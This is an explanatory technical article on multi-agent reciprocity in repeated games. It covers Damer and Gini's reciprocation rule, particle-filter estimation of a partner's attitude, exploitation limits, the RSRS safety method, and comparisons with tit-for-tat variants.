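|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 + 3*A* | 5*A* |
| **Agent defects** | 5 | 1 + *A* |

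Against a partner that cooperates, cooperation is better if 3 + 3*A* is more than 5, so *A* must be above 2/3. Damer and Gini give this threshold as about 0.66. Against a partner that defects, 5*A* must be more than 1 + *A*, so *A* need only be above 1/4. The second threshold is lower because an agent that helps a defector loses 1 and its partner gains 4, whereas an agent that helps a cooperator loses 2 and its partner gains 3.

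Two players with attitudes below 1/4 always defect, and two with attitudes above 2/3 always cooperate. When both attitudes are between these values, each player wants to cooperate only if the other defects. The modified game then resembles Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants to swerve only if the other doesn't. It has one equilibrium in which only the agent cooperates and another in which only its partner does. If each expects the other to cooperate, both defect.

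There is also a third equilibrium, in which both players randomise. If they have the same attitude *A*, each cooperates with probability

(4*A* − 1)/(1 + *A*)

This probability of cooperating rises from 0 at an attitude of 1/4 to 1 at 2/3. At 0.5, each player cooperates two-thirds of the time. Given several rounds, a partner could therefore tell an agent at 0.5 from a hostile one, so Damer and Gini's remark that the two look the same is too pessimistic for this equilibrium.

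A cooperativeness below 1/4 does not change an agent's action, so its partner sees no difference. Two agents that start from a belief of 0 and add 0.1 therefore keep defecting. The addition would have to be larger than 1/4 to change their first move.

Qi and Vul encountered the same lack of information. One of their agents tried to infer how much weight its partner put on the agent's payoff. In varied prisoner's dilemmas, it could not determine the exact weight for a spiteful partner, because every partner with a negative weight tended to defect all the time. Its estimates became much more accurate when the games included other symmetric payoff structures.

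Giving the players intermediate levels of cooperation doesn't always solve the problem. In the graded donation game with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the ratio of cost to gain is 1/3 at every level, so an agent that chose its level through the modified game would give nothing if its attitude were below 1/3 and everything if it were above. Cooperation can climb gradually in that game only if the agent sets its level directly.

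Small attitudes do affect how much an agent helps if it loses little by helping a little and loses more with each further bit of help. Suppose that an agent helping at level *x* loses *x*² instead of *x*, and its partner still gains 3*x*. An agent with attitude *A* then maximises 3*Ax* − *x*², so it chooses a level of 1.5*A*, up to the limit of 1. It helps at level 0.15 when its attitude is 0.1 and at level 0.3 when its attitude is 0.2, so its partner can see each increase.

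## How does the agent learn its partner's attitude, and what did the experiments show?

The reciprocation rule adds *R* to an estimate of the partner's attitude, but the agent's only evidence is one action per game. That action depends on three things the agent cannot see: the partner's attitude, the partner's belief about the agent's attitude, and the method the partner uses to pick an equilibrium when the modified game has several. No formula turns the observed action into an estimate of all three. But given any attitude, belief and method, the agent can construct the modified game as the partner would, find the equilibrium, and read off the probability of each action. Damer and Gini's agent therefore keeps a large set of guesses about all three and checks how well each guess fits the partner's actions.

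### Weighting the guesses

This technique is called a particle filter. Each particle is one complete guess, made up of an attitude, a belief and a method, and its weight is the agent's confidence in that guess. After each game, the agent applies Bayes' rule to this finite list of guesses. It multiplies each weight by the probability of the partner's actual action under that guess, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1.

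This example uses three particles and the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. All three particles have attitudes between 1/4 and 2/3. In that range, either both players randomise or only one cooperates, depending on the equilibrium. The probabilities for randomising players come from the formula given earlier. The agent starts with equal confidence in all three particles. The partner cooperates in the first game and defects in the second.

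| Attitude and belief | Method | Probability of cooperation | Starting weight | Weight after game 1 | Weight after game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Both randomise | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | Both randomise | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | Only the partner cooperates | 1 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0 |

In the first update, the agent multiplies the starting weights by 0.15, 0.67 and 1 to get 0.05, 0.22 and 0.33. It then divides each result by their sum, about 0.61, to get the new weights. The weighted average of the attitudes rises from 0.43 to 0.48, so an agent with *R* = 0.1 adopts an attitude of 0.58. The partner's defection in the second game rules out the third particle, and the average falls back to 0.43.

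The agent has to guess the partner's belief about the agent's attitude as well as the partner's own attitude, because the belief can affect the partner's action more. When both players randomise in this game, each cooperates with the probability that makes the other indifferent between its two actions. How often the partner cooperates then depends on the attitude it believes the agent has, not on its own. An agent that treated the partner's actions as direct evidence of the partner's attitude would therefore misjudge that attitude.

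### Keeping the guesses varied

As the agent sees more actions, a few particles end up with most of the weight. The effective number of particles, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, measures this. It equals the number of particles when all weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. In the illustration, it falls from 3 to 2.3 after the first game and to 1.9 after the second. Discarding the unlikely particles and copying the likely ones doesn't solve the problem, because identical copies add no new guesses.

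In their 2010 and 2012 papers, Damer and Gini use a regularised particle filter, which adds noise to the copies:

1. The agent starts with 400 particles, each with a weight of 0.0025. It draws their attitudes and beliefs from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their methods at random from the possible starting parameters of the Lemke-Howson algorithm.
2. As long as the effective number stays above 200, the agent only updates the weights after each game.
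3. Otherwise it builds a new set. It picks an old particle with probability proportional to its weight, adds noise to the attitude and belief, and sometimes switches the method. It keeps the result with a probability equal to the one the new particle gives to the partner's latest action, and it repeats this until it has 400 particles.

The noise has a standard deviation of *N*^(−1/6) times that of the current particles, where *N* is the number of particles. For 400 particles the factor is about 0.37, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.18 when that of the particles is 0.5, and about 0.018 when it is 0.05. The agent therefore searches more narrowly as its guesses converge.

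Methods have no natural order, so the agent cannot move a particle to a nearby method and can only switch it to a random one. To set the chance of a switch, the agent tries 100 values and keeps the one under which the remaining particles would best reproduce a particle that it leaves out.

The 2008 version was more cumbersome. Damer and Gini used 200 particles and resampled after every game. They first tried noise of a constant size, but too little made learning very slow and too much kept the estimates from settling. The best level left an error of slightly under 0.2. They then made the noise proportional to the agent's estimate of its own error, which it took from a lookup table. To build the table, they simulated many games and recorded how often agents with a given error assigned a high or low probability to the partner's actual action. This worked, but it required knowing in advance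 what distribution the games came from, whereas the later noise rule needs only the particles.

Resampling only below a threshold may also have helped. *A critical analysis of resampling strategies for the regularized particle filter* (Carmier, Kyrgyzov and Cournède, 2017) shows that resampling at every step can prevent a filter of this kind from converging on the correct distribution. With a factor of 0.37, the noise added at each resampling increases the standard deviation of the particles by about 7 percent. This partly undoes what the agent has learned, which may explain the failure to converge.

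### Partners that do not change

Damer and Gini first tested the regularised filter on partners with a fixed attitude, belief and method. They drew each partner's attitude and belief from the same bell curve that the agent used for its initial particles, and averaged the results over 100 sequences of 100 games. In this test, the agent predicted the partner's action probabilities and played the best reply for itself instead of following the reciprocation rule.

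After 10 to 20 games, the agent's payoff was close to that of an agent that knew the partner's attitude, belief and method from the start. Damer and Gini (2011), in *Friend or Foe?*, also report very accurate predictions after 15 to 20 games, compared with the hundreds that they say other algorithms need even when the game stays the same. The comparison is somewhat unfair because those algorithms may start with much less information. Damer and Gini's agent sees every payoff and knows how its partner makes decisions, apart from three unknown settings.

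The agent predicted its partner well even though it still had the wrong equilibrium method about 12 percent of the time at the end. Damer and Gini explain that the method makes no difference for some partners, such as one with an attitude and belief of −1. In that case each player's modified payoff is its own payoff minus the other's, so the modified game is zero-sum. A zero-sum game with random payoffs almost always has a single equilibrium, which every method finds. At the other extreme, a partner with an attitude and belief of 1 hardly changes its behaviour if either value shifts a little, so the agent cannot determine the values exactly, but this does not hurt its predictions.

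When each player had two actions, the agent predicted its partner's play very well but estimated the partner's attitude and belief poorly, because a choice between two actions gives little information about either. With 32 actions, the estimates were good, but the predictions were worse because the partner had more actions to choose from.

Damer and Gini also tried drawing the payoffs from a Gaussian distribution, which removes the plateau of cooperation but had no significant effect on the speed of learning. In another variant, each action added a fixed amount to each player's payoff whatever the other player did. A partner's best action then depends only on its own attitude, so the agent learned the attitude very quickly but could not learn the belief or the method. The graded donation game has this structure, so cooperativeness is much easier to estimate there than in the random games.

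When the two players' payoffs were strongly correlated, predictions stayed accurate but attitudes became harder to learn, especially if the correlation was negative. An attitude *A* multiplies every payoff by 1 + *A* if the players' payoffs are identical, and by 1 − *A* if they are exact opposites. Neither changes which action is best when *A* is strictly between −1 and 1, so a player's actions do not reveal its attitude in these extreme cases. An agent in nearly pure conflict would therefore have trouble learning whether its partner was willing to cooperate, though it would also have little to gain from knowing.

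### Partners that change

A partner that reciprocates changes its attitude over time, so the agent has to track those changes. Damer and Gini (2012) tested two kinds of random change over 100 sequences of 100 games each.

In the first test, the partner's attitude and belief drifted by a random amount after every game, with a standard deviation of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 or 0.5. Accuracy fell as the drift increased, but payoffs remained high. Even at 0.5, which is half the distance from indifference to full cooperation, the predictions were as good as picking the partner's action correctly from 16 options 55 percent of the time. However, the agent identified the method correctly more often when the drift was large, which Damer and Gini attribute to partners moving out of the regions where the method has no effect.

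The result for the largest drift may be less impressive than it looks. Damer and Gini do not mention any limit on how far the values could move. Without one, a drift of 0.5 per game would typically move a partner's attitude about 5 from its starting value within 100 games. A partner with an attitude of 5 cares almost entirely about the agent's payoff, and a further change of 0.5 hardly affects what it does.

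In the second test, each game had a fixed chance that a new partner with a newly drawn attitude and belief would replace the old one without notice. Damer and Gini tried chances of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.25, and concluded that learning is impossible above 0.05. A partner stays for 20 games on average at 0.05, which is about as long as the agent needs to learn, and for only four at 0.25. They tested nothing between 0.05 and 0.25, so the exact limit is uncertain. In a third test, which combined drift with replacement, the predictions were much worse, but the agent still earned more than it would have without learning.

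These tests show that the filter can track a changing partner, but the changes were random and did not depend on the agent's behaviour. The 2012 paper compares the agent's payoffs with those of best replies, so the agent was probably playing best replies again. If so, Damer and Gini tested the filter and the reciprocation rule together only in self-play.

### Two agents that learn about each other

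In self-play, each agent tries to learn an attitude that the other keeps changing. For the 2010 experiment, Damer and Gini had each agent assume that its partner's attitude and belief drifted randomly by about 0.1 per game. The assumption is wrong, since the partner's attitude should mostly rise, but it kept the particles spread out enough to track the increase.

The climb took about 30 games with *R* = 0.1, three times as long as with exact readings, and the agents then earned roughly as much as two fully cooperative ones. The 2010 result is an average over only ten sequences, but the 2011 paper used 100 sequences of 100 games and also found that both agents benefited. In some games their average payoff exceeded the expected maximum for full cooperation because the random games happened to have high payoffs.

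In his dissertation, Damer extended the runs to 1,000 games, averaged the results over 100 runs, and plotted the level of cooperation as well as the payoff. Payoffs level off so early that a payoff curve alone can't show whether agents reached a cooperation level of 1 or stopped a third of the way there.

The agents also had to agree on an equilibrium. Each one plays according to the method it has learned from its partner, so if two agents started with different methods and learned each other's at the same moment, they would swap methods and still disagree. Their high payoffs suggest that this rarely lasted, presumably because one agent usually settled on a method before the other did.

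### Why did agents that added nothing also cooperate?

In 2012, Damer and Gini compared seven reciprocation levels over 100 games of self-play, and only the negative levels failed to produce cooperation. The cooperation at *R* = 0 is hard to reconcile with Damer's remark that agents that only respond to existing cooperation will wait for each other.

He may have had a slightly different agent in mind, because the passage describes one that constructs the modified game from its estimates of both its partner's attitude and its partner's belief. Such an agent would act with the attitude its partner expects of it, whereas an agent with *R* = 0 copies its partner's attitude. But copying agents with exact estimates would also stay at 0, so this difference does not explain the result.

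The estimation errors discussed earlier, which the lower limit of 0 turns into an upward bias, remain the likelier explanation. Damer and Gini do not draw this inference, but regularised filters are noisy. Giremus and Tourneret, who used them for satellite navigation, note that they avoid collapsing onto a few particles "at the expense of noisy state estimates". The drift that the agents assume in self-play adds more noise.

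To estimate how strong the push could be, suppose two agents with *R* = 0 both start at 0, and each reads the other's latest attitude with an independent, bell-shaped error that has a standard deviation of 0.1. The average attitude is 0.04 after one update and 0.2 after ten, and 0.2 is already enough for most of the gains from cooperation. In the long run, the effects of the upper and lower limits balance and attitudes average 0.5.

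The same model gives an average of about 0.05 for *R* = −0.05, consistent with the report that negative levels did not work. But if the errors had a standard deviation of 0.25, agents with *R* = −0.05 would average roughly 0.3 and should have cooperated too. Real estimation errors tend to persist from one game to the next and are probably largest at the start, when the particles are most spread out. An early overestimate could by itself lift both agents above 0, and with *R* = 0 nothing would systematically bring them back down.

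A direct test would be to run two agents with *R* = 0 that know each other's true attitudes. If noise is the cause, their attitudes should stay at 0. Plotting the attitudes of agents that have to estimate each other's would also show whether they wander around 0.5, as the model predicts.

### Partners the filter was not built for

All the partners in these experiments were simulated and chose their actions exactly as the filter assumes. Each had an attitude and a belief, constructed a modified game, and played an equilibrium that the Lemke-Howson algorithm could find. Damer acknowledges in his dissertation that the filter "will fail to learn any strategy which it does not consider", although adding more strategies to the list is easy.

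Even small departures from equilibrium play could cause problems. An equilibrium often gives positive probability to only a few of the 16 actions and 0 to the rest. If a partner picks one of the other actions even once by mistake, the agent multiplies the correct particle's weight by 0 and eliminates it. Noise can later produce a similar particle, but until then the agent relies on worse guesses. Giving every action a small minimum probability would probably reduce the problem.

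Damer (2011), in *Cooperation between Self-Interested Agents in Normal Form Games*, gives an example of a partner that the model cannot represent, one that cooperates when little is at stake and stops when the stakes are high. A single number for attitude averages over the two kinds of game, so the agent would expect too much cooperation in high-stakes games, where a mistake does the most harm. None of the experiments included a partner that deliberately tried to mislead the filter.

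Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, also used a particle filter. Their simulated agents have a richer model of the partner but play a simpler game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each particle includes the partner's general tendency to cooperate, how strongly it responds to the agent's earlier moves, how consistently it behaves, and how much it cares about the agent's payoff. Damer and Gini's particles don't include the partner's response to the agent's moves, so their agent has to treat reciprocation as random drift. Albarracin and colleagues' agent also falls back on a simpler prediction when its particles disagree. Damer and Gini had suggested in 2008 that an agent should consider its own uncertainty when choosing an attitude, but their rule adds the same *R* however uncertain the estimate is.

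Better estimates alone did not produce cooperation. Albarracin and colleagues gave each agent a fixed weight λ on its partner's payoff and 1 − λ on its own, which corresponds to an attitude of λ/(1 − λ). With λ = 0, agents that learned about their partners hardly cooperated more than agents that did not. When both agents had the same λ, they cooperated in half the rounds at a λ of about 0.4. This corresponds to an attitude of 0.67, the level above which an agent in this game cooperates with a cooperator. When an agent with λ = 0.6 met a partner with λ = 0, the partner earned 5 more per round than the agent, because the agent kept cooperating while the partner defected. The filter could detect the partner's indifference, but the agent could not respond because its λ was fixed. The reciprocation rule lets the agent respond by making its attitude depend on its estimate.

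Damer and Gini's experiments also had no human partners, but there is some evidence that people form similar estimates. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025), participants predicted how others would choose between two ways of dividing payoffs. A model that reweighted a continuous range of possible motives after each choice matched their predictions better than over 15,000 models that sorted people into types. But participants expected others to dislike being behind more than being ahead. One fixed attitude cannot express this, because it gives a partner's payoff the same weight whoever is ahead. The choices were also one-sided, so participants did not have to work out what the other person expected of them.

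Computing time limits the method even with ideal partners. The agent has to find an equilibrium for each of its 400 particles after every game, and it has to find more when it resamples because it rejects some of the new particles. The time to find each equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of actions. At 32 actions, Damer and Gini could run only ten sequences and judged the computing time prohibitive. Many practical problems involve far more actions, which is one reason Wang and colleagues used a neural network to estimate cooperativeness instead.

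## How much can an exploitative partner take, and how large should the addition be?

In the graded donation game with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, an agent with *R* = 0.1 loses 0.1 a round to an unconditional defector, which gains 0.3. But an exploitative partner can gain much more by cooperating almost fully.

### The most profitable way to treat the agent

These calculations continue the earlier illustration and do not come from Damer and Gini. If a partner always plays *y*, the agent plays *y* + 0.1, and the partner earns 3(*y* + 0.1) − *y* = 2*y* + 0.3 a round. The partner's payoff rises with *y* until *y* is 0.9, when the agent reaches its upper limit of 1. Above 0.9, the partner gives more and gets nothing extra in return.

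| Partner's level | Agent's level | Partner's payoff per round | Agent's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Two agents that follow the rule eventually earn 2 each a round, but either could earn 2.1 by holding its cooperation at 0.9, so they are not in a Nash equilibrium. A partner that holds back this way gains only *cR* = 0.1 a round, but the agent loses *bR* = 0.3.

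A more complicated pattern of moves would not earn the partner more in the long run. The agent's next level depends only on the partner's current one, so the partner can consider each round separately. If the partner gives 0.1 more, it loses 0.1 now and gains 0.3 in the next round, as long as the agent is below its limit. This is worthwhile if the chance of another round is above one third. If the chance is lower, the partner does best by never cooperating. If the partner knows which round is the last, it gives nothing in that round, earning 3 while a fully cooperative agent loses 1.

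The rule also limits how far any partner can get ahead. The agent never gives more than 0.1 above what it received in the previous round. If it starts from a belief of 0, its total giving over *N* rounds exceeds its partner's by at most 0.1*N*. Each unit of that difference puts the partner's payoff 4 ahead, because the agent loses 1 and the partner gains 3. The partner's lead is therefore at most 0.4 a round on average, even if it defects at the end. An unconditional defector reaches this limit exactly, and a partner that keeps giving 0.9 approaches it in a long game.

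For a while, the agent is better off with the partner that holds at 0.9 than with a copy of itself. That partner can go straight to 0.9 in the first round, whereas two copies have to climb gradually. After ten rounds, the agent has earned 17.9 with this partner but would have earned 11 with a copy. The copy becomes the better partner only after round 33.

These results assume that the agent reads its partner's level exactly. If it reads every level 0.05 too high, it gives 0.15 to a defector. Smoothing the estimate delays the agent's response, which makes defection more attractive, but it does not raise the limit on the partner's lead. With *α* = 0.02, a value that Wang and colleagues used, the agent takes many rounds to reciprocate an increase in cooperation. Cooperating is then worthwhile for the partner only if the chance of another round is above about 96 percent.

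### Choosing the reciprocation level

A smaller addition reduces the loss to defectors but slows the rise in cooperation with willing partners. The best size depends on how common each kind of partner is and how long the game lasts. Suppose an agent plays *N* rounds with one partner. With probability *p*, the partner follows the same rule with the same *R*. Otherwise, it is an unconditional defector. This derivation is also an illustration and does not come from Damer and Gini.

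With a willing partner, both players are at *tR* in round *t*, and each earns (*b* − *c*)(1 − *tR*) less than it would under full cooperation. Over the 1/*R* rounds of the climb, the shortfall adds up to

(*b* − *c*)(1/*R* − 1)/2

With *R* = 0.1, this is 9, the same shortfall as in the earlier example. With a defector, the agent loses *cR* in each of the *N* rounds. Its expected loss is therefore

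*p*(*b* − *c*)(1/*R* − 1)/2 + (1 − *p*)*NcR*

The first term falls as *R* grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the value that minimises their sum:

*R* = √[ *p*(*b* − *c*) / (2(1 − *p*)*Nc*) ]

If half of all partners are willing and the game lasts 100 rounds, the best *R* is exactly 0.1, the value that Damer and Gini usually use. The match is a coincidence, because they did not derive their value this way. *R* does not have to be very precise, since halving or doubling it from 0.1 raises the expected loss from 9.5 to 12.

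The best value changes considerably with the length of the game and the share of willing partners:

| Rounds | 10% of partners willing | 50% willing | 90% willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

When the game is ten times as long, the best *R* is about a third as large, because the climb happens only once but the agent keeps losing to a defector until the game ends. Over 1,000 rounds with half of all partners willing, the expected loss is 54.5 with *R* = 0.1 and about 31 with *R* = 0.03. The agent should add nothing if very few partners are willing, which for 100 rounds means fewer than about one in a hundred.

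The best *R* depends on several of the assumptions. If every climb takes three times as long as with exact readings, as it did in Damer and Gini's experiments, the first term roughly triples and the best *R* for 100 rounds rises from 0.10 to about 0.17. A larger addition also helps with partners that return slightly less than they receive, because cooperation with them collapses unless *R* exceeds the amount they hold back. In the random games, the player making the standing offer may lose less than the second term implies, or nothing, if the partner knows about the offer.

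Damer and Gini left it to future work to calculate *R* from the game and from the agent's estimate of its partner. The formula suggests that after many rounds without a response, the agent should consider its partner more likely to be a defector, which lowers *p* and therefore *R*. Damer and Gini's agent does not make this adjustment.

### Partners that ignore the agent or only appear to cooperate

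In his dissertation, Damer describes two simple ways to take advantage of an agent that always adds the same amount. One is to ignore the agent's offers. The partner then does slightly better than it would with an indifferent agent, without sacrificing anything. In the graded donation game, though, such a partner earns 0.3 a round when it could earn 2.1, so a patient partner that understood the agent would cooperate. The standing offer mostly benefits partners that are impatient or do not notice that the agent responds to them.

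A partner can also choose actions that look cooperative but barely lower its own payoff, or even raise it. Suppose that in a random game the agent's best action is obvious to both players, and the partner can reply with Left or Right. Left gives the partner 0.80 and the agent 0.20, while Right gives them 0.79 and 0.70. Choosing Right lowers the partner's payoff by 0.01 and raises the agent's by 0.50, so any partner with an attitude above 0.02 would choose it.

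The agent can conclude only that its partner's attitude is above 0.02. But if its particles still follow their initial bell curve, the average attitude of the remaining particles rises from 0 to about 0.8. The agent then adopts an attitude of 0.9 for the next game, in which the partner may have much more to gain by being selfish. Falsely announcing a positive attitude serves the same purpose, but actual help is harder to dismiss.

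The agent would eventually correct its estimate of a partner that helped only when helping required little sacrifice. Each time the partner refused a favour that required more, the agent would learn that the partner's attitude was below a certain value. However, an agent that expects attitudes to drift gives less and less weight to old refusals, so the partner might be able to repair its reputation with another small sacrifice. Damer and Gini did not measure how much a partner could gain from this.

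### Limiting the damage from a wrong prediction

The particle filter also predicts what the partner will do. The agent could respond directly with the action that has the highest payoff if the prediction is right, but that action can do badly if the prediction is wrong. In *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, Damer and Gini (2017) propose a compromise called Restricted Stackelberg Response with Safety (RSRS).

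In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower sees it before choosing an action. RSRS treats the agent as a possible leader. It looks for the strategy with the highest expected payoff if the partner acts as predicted with probability *w*, and otherwise knows the agent's strategy and chooses the best reply for itself. A second number, *r*, limits how far the agent's expected payoff can fall below its safety value, whatever the partner does. The safety value is the amount the agent can guarantee itself in that game.

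Damer and Gini demonstrate the method in a version of rock-paper-scissors with five actions: Rock, Spock, Paper, Lizard and Scissors. Each action beats two others and loses to two. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, but both players also gain or lose 0.5 depending on which actions they choose, so they share some interests. An agent can guarantee itself 0 by choosing all five actions equally often.

Suppose the agent predicts Rock. If it always plays Spock, it earns 1.5 when the prediction is right. But a partner that knows this will play Paper, which leaves the agent with −0.5. A partner that only wants to hurt the agent will play Lizard, which leaves it with −1.5. If the agent instead plays Spock 60 percent of the time and Scissors 40 percent, it earns 0.7 against Rock, and Rock is now also a best reply for the partner.

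When *r* is large enough to allow both strategies, RSRS switches from the mixture to Spock at *w* = 0.6. The switch gains 0.8 if the prediction is right and loses 1.2 against a partner that knows the agent's strategy. Since 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.4 × 1.2, the expected gain and loss are equal at that point.

The agent gets 0.7 only if the partner breaks a tie by choosing Rock. Against the mixture, Rock and Paper both give the partner 0.3, but Paper gives the agent −0.1. The agent can make Rock strictly better for the partner by playing Scissors slightly more often. With 59 percent Spock and 41 percent Scissors, for example, it still earns 0.68 against Rock.

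In a repeated game, the agent adjusts *r* and *w* as it learns. It raises *r* when it earns more than its safety value and lowers *r* when it earns less, so it mostly risks what it has already won. It sets *w* by comparing two explanations of the partner's past actions. Either the partner followed the prediction, or it tended to choose actions that did well against the agent's strategy.

Damer and Gini averaged their results over 100 runs of RSRS, each lasting 100 games. They deliberately kept the prediction crude, basing it on how often the partner had chosen each action. In the five-action game, the agent needed 10 to 20 games to recognise a partner that knew its strategy and played the best reply, after which the agent did well. When the partner tried to minimise the agent's payoff, the agent quickly fell back on the safe strategy.

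The agent had more trouble with a partner that watched for 50 games and then played a best reply to the play it had seen. By then, the agent had built up a large allowance for risk and strongly believed that its partner was not exploiting it, so it was slow to react. A partner that behaves predictably for long enough can therefore weaken both safeguards.

RSRS can help players reach a good outcome when commitment is enough to produce one. In the version of the Traveller's Dilemma that Damer and Gini used, each player names a number from 1 to 10, and both receive the lower number. If the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one also gets a bonus of 1, and the other pays a penalty of 1. In the Nash equilibrium, both name 1. But if an agent commits to 10, its partner's best replies are 9 and 10, which leave the agent with 8 and 10 respectively. Methods that assumed the partner would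 respond to a commitment did well in this game against a partner that did respond.

This does not work in the prisoner's dilemma. Damer points out that RSRS never chooses an action that is worse than another whatever the partner does, as cooperation is in this game. RSRS accounts for how the partner will respond to the agent's strategy in the current game, but not for how cooperation now might lead to cooperation later. In the graded donation game, it would give nothing to anyone, like an unconditional defector.

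Damer planned to combine RSRS with the reciprocation rule, but his dissertation two years later still presents them as separate methods. Damer and Gini recognise that RSRS may be too cautious with a mildly hostile partner, because it gets only the safety value when offering the partner a larger reward for cooperating might work better.

### How much should an agent concede?

Two agents that both follow the reciprocation rule come to cooperate equally, but a self-interested agent might hold out for more than an equal share. *The Gift Exchange Game* (Damer, Gini and Rosenschein, 2019) studies this problem in a game where players take turns and no information is hidden. On each turn, a player chooses a point on or inside a circle of radius 1. One coordinate is the player's own payoff and the other is its partner's.

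A player can keep 1 and give 0, or it can give both players about 0.71. Small gifts and small punishments reduce a player's own payoff very little, because it still keeps 0.98 whether it gives its partner 0.2 or takes 0.2 away. If both players keep everything, each averages 0.5 a turn, compared with 0.71 if they always share equally.

The best strategy depends on how the partner behaves. If the partner responds only to the agent's last move, the agent can try different gifts and learn which brings the best return. If instead the partner learns, the agent does better by committing to a fixed way of responding, so that the partner learns to do what the agent wants.

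Damer and colleagues describe a strategy of this second kind. The agent sets a target τ for what it receives. If the partner gives at least τ, the agent gives √(1 − τ²) in return. If the partner gives less, the agent chooses a response that keeps its own payoff at least τ/√(1 − τ²) times the partner's over the two moves. With a target of 0.9, a partner that complies averages 0.44 a turn and the agent averages 0.9. If the partner keeps everything for itself, the agent responds by taking 0.62 from it. The partner then averages 0.19, so it does better by complying. The agent's average also falls, to 0.39.

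If the partner always finds its best reply, the agent can set a target as close to 1 as it likes. This resembles the extortionate strategies studied in the prisoner's dilemma. But a partner that has to learn its best reply gains little by complying with a very greedy target, so it takes longer to learn to comply. Meanwhile, punishing the partner lowers the agent's own reward.

Damer searched for the best response strategies by computer. He randomly changed candidate strategies, kept those that earned the most against a learning partner, and gradually made the changes smaller. He varied the agent's patience through a discount factor, which can represent the chance that the game ends after each move, so a higher value means the agent cares less about the future.

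In a version with 16 points around the circle and no discounting, the agent punished severely, and its partner's best reply was to give it 0.92. The agent gave 0.38 in return only occasionally. As the discount factor rose to 0.08, the agent accepted smaller gifts and punished less, until it offered a nearly equal split. An impatient agent is less willing to accept losses from punishing now to get more from its partner later.

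How the partner learned had a smaller effect. A partner that spent more time trying different options learned less efficiently, and the best strategy against it demanded slightly less. But a strategy's earnings could depend heavily on which learner Damer had optimised it against. One strategy earned 1.95 against a simple search algorithm and only 0.74 against another learner. Strategies optimised against learners that explored more widely were more reliable, and one earned between 1.81 and 1.86 against all five learners that Damer tried.

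Both approaches do badly against copies of themselves. Two agents that try to learn each other's behaviour usually do little better than if they had kept everything for themselves. Two committed agents may keep punishing each other and average as little as 0.

### Conceding gradually and forgiving less over time

Damer's last strategy starts with a high target and lowers it if the partner does not comply. The agent tracks how much payoff the partner has lost by refusing instead of complying, and sets its target according to this loss. A partner can therefore bargain the target down only by giving up some of its own payoff.

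The best schedule depends on what kind of partner the agent expects. In Damer's searches, the agent held out longer when its partner was more likely to be a learner or to lower its own target. When the learner explored more, the agent started with a slightly lower target but waited for the partner to lose more before conceding. This seems to conflict with Damer's summary, in which agents concede sooner if they expect their partner to learn slowly. Both may hold, because a partner that explores more also loses more in each round, so waiting for a larger loss need not take more rounds.

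Lowering the target does not by itself prevent deadlock. If both agents have a target of 0.71 and the last gift was 0, the strategy responds with another gift of 0, even though both would accept an equal split. Damer solves this by having the agent treat each gift as slightly larger than it was, adding θ/*n* in round *n*, where θ is a fixed positive number. The addition has the same purpose as *R*, but it shrinks as the game goes on, so the loss it causes per round approaches 0. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … still grows without limit, so the additions can break a deadlock however late the two targets become compatible.

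The same idea would help in the graded donation game. For example, an agent could add 0.5/*n* in round *n* instead of a constant 0.1. Two such agents play 0.5, 0.75 and 0.92 in the first three rounds and reach full cooperation in the fourth. They each fall short of full cooperation by 1.7 in total, compared with 9 under the constant addition. Over 100 rounds, the agent loses 2.6 to an unconditional defector, compared with 10.

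The disadvantage is slow recovery if cooperation breaks down later. If both agents fall to 0 in round 100, their next additions are only about 0.005, and they need about 640 more rounds to return to full cooperation. Two agents with a constant *R* of 0.1 would need ten rounds. The agent could restart the sequence after a breakdown, but a partner that learned this could cause breakdowns to collect the large early additions again.

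## How does the rule compare with tit-for-tat and its forgiving variants?

Even agents with a shrinking addition recover faster than two tit-for-tat players, who never return to full cooperation without outside help once it has broken down. Game theorists knew of this weakness long before Damer and Gini began their work, and they proposed several more forgiving strategies.

### Strategies as responses

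After a partner gives *y*, tit-for-tat gives *y* back, while the reciprocation rule gives *y* + *R*, up to a limit of 1.

Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after cooperation, and after a defection it still cooperates with probability *q*, its generosity. Per Molander studied this kind of generosity in 1985, and Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund made the strategy well known in 1992. If the partner cooperates with probability *y*, the agent cooperates in the next round with probability

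*q* + (1 − *q*)*y*

The same formula gives the agent's level in the graded donation game:

| Partner's last level | Tit-for-tat | Generous, *q* = 0.1 | Generous, *q* = 1/3 | Reciprocation rule, *R* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When *q* equals *R*, generous tit-for-tat and the reciprocation rule respond identically to full cooperation and to none. An agent in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma is playing generous tit-for-tat if it reads its partner's last action as a level of 0 or 1, adds *R*, and cooperates with the resulting probability. The two strategies differ only if the agent can recognise intermediate levels of cooperation, as Damer and Gini's agent tries to do.

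### What one mistake does

Suppose two players with the same strategy have been cooperating in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and one of them defects by mistake. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the strategies compare as follows:

| Strategy | After one mistaken defection | Average payoff against an unconditional defector in a long game |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | The players take turns defecting until the next mistake | 1 |
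| Tit-for-two-tats | Neither player retaliates | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, *q* = 1/3 | Two more defections on average | 0.67 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | One round in which both defect | 0.5 |
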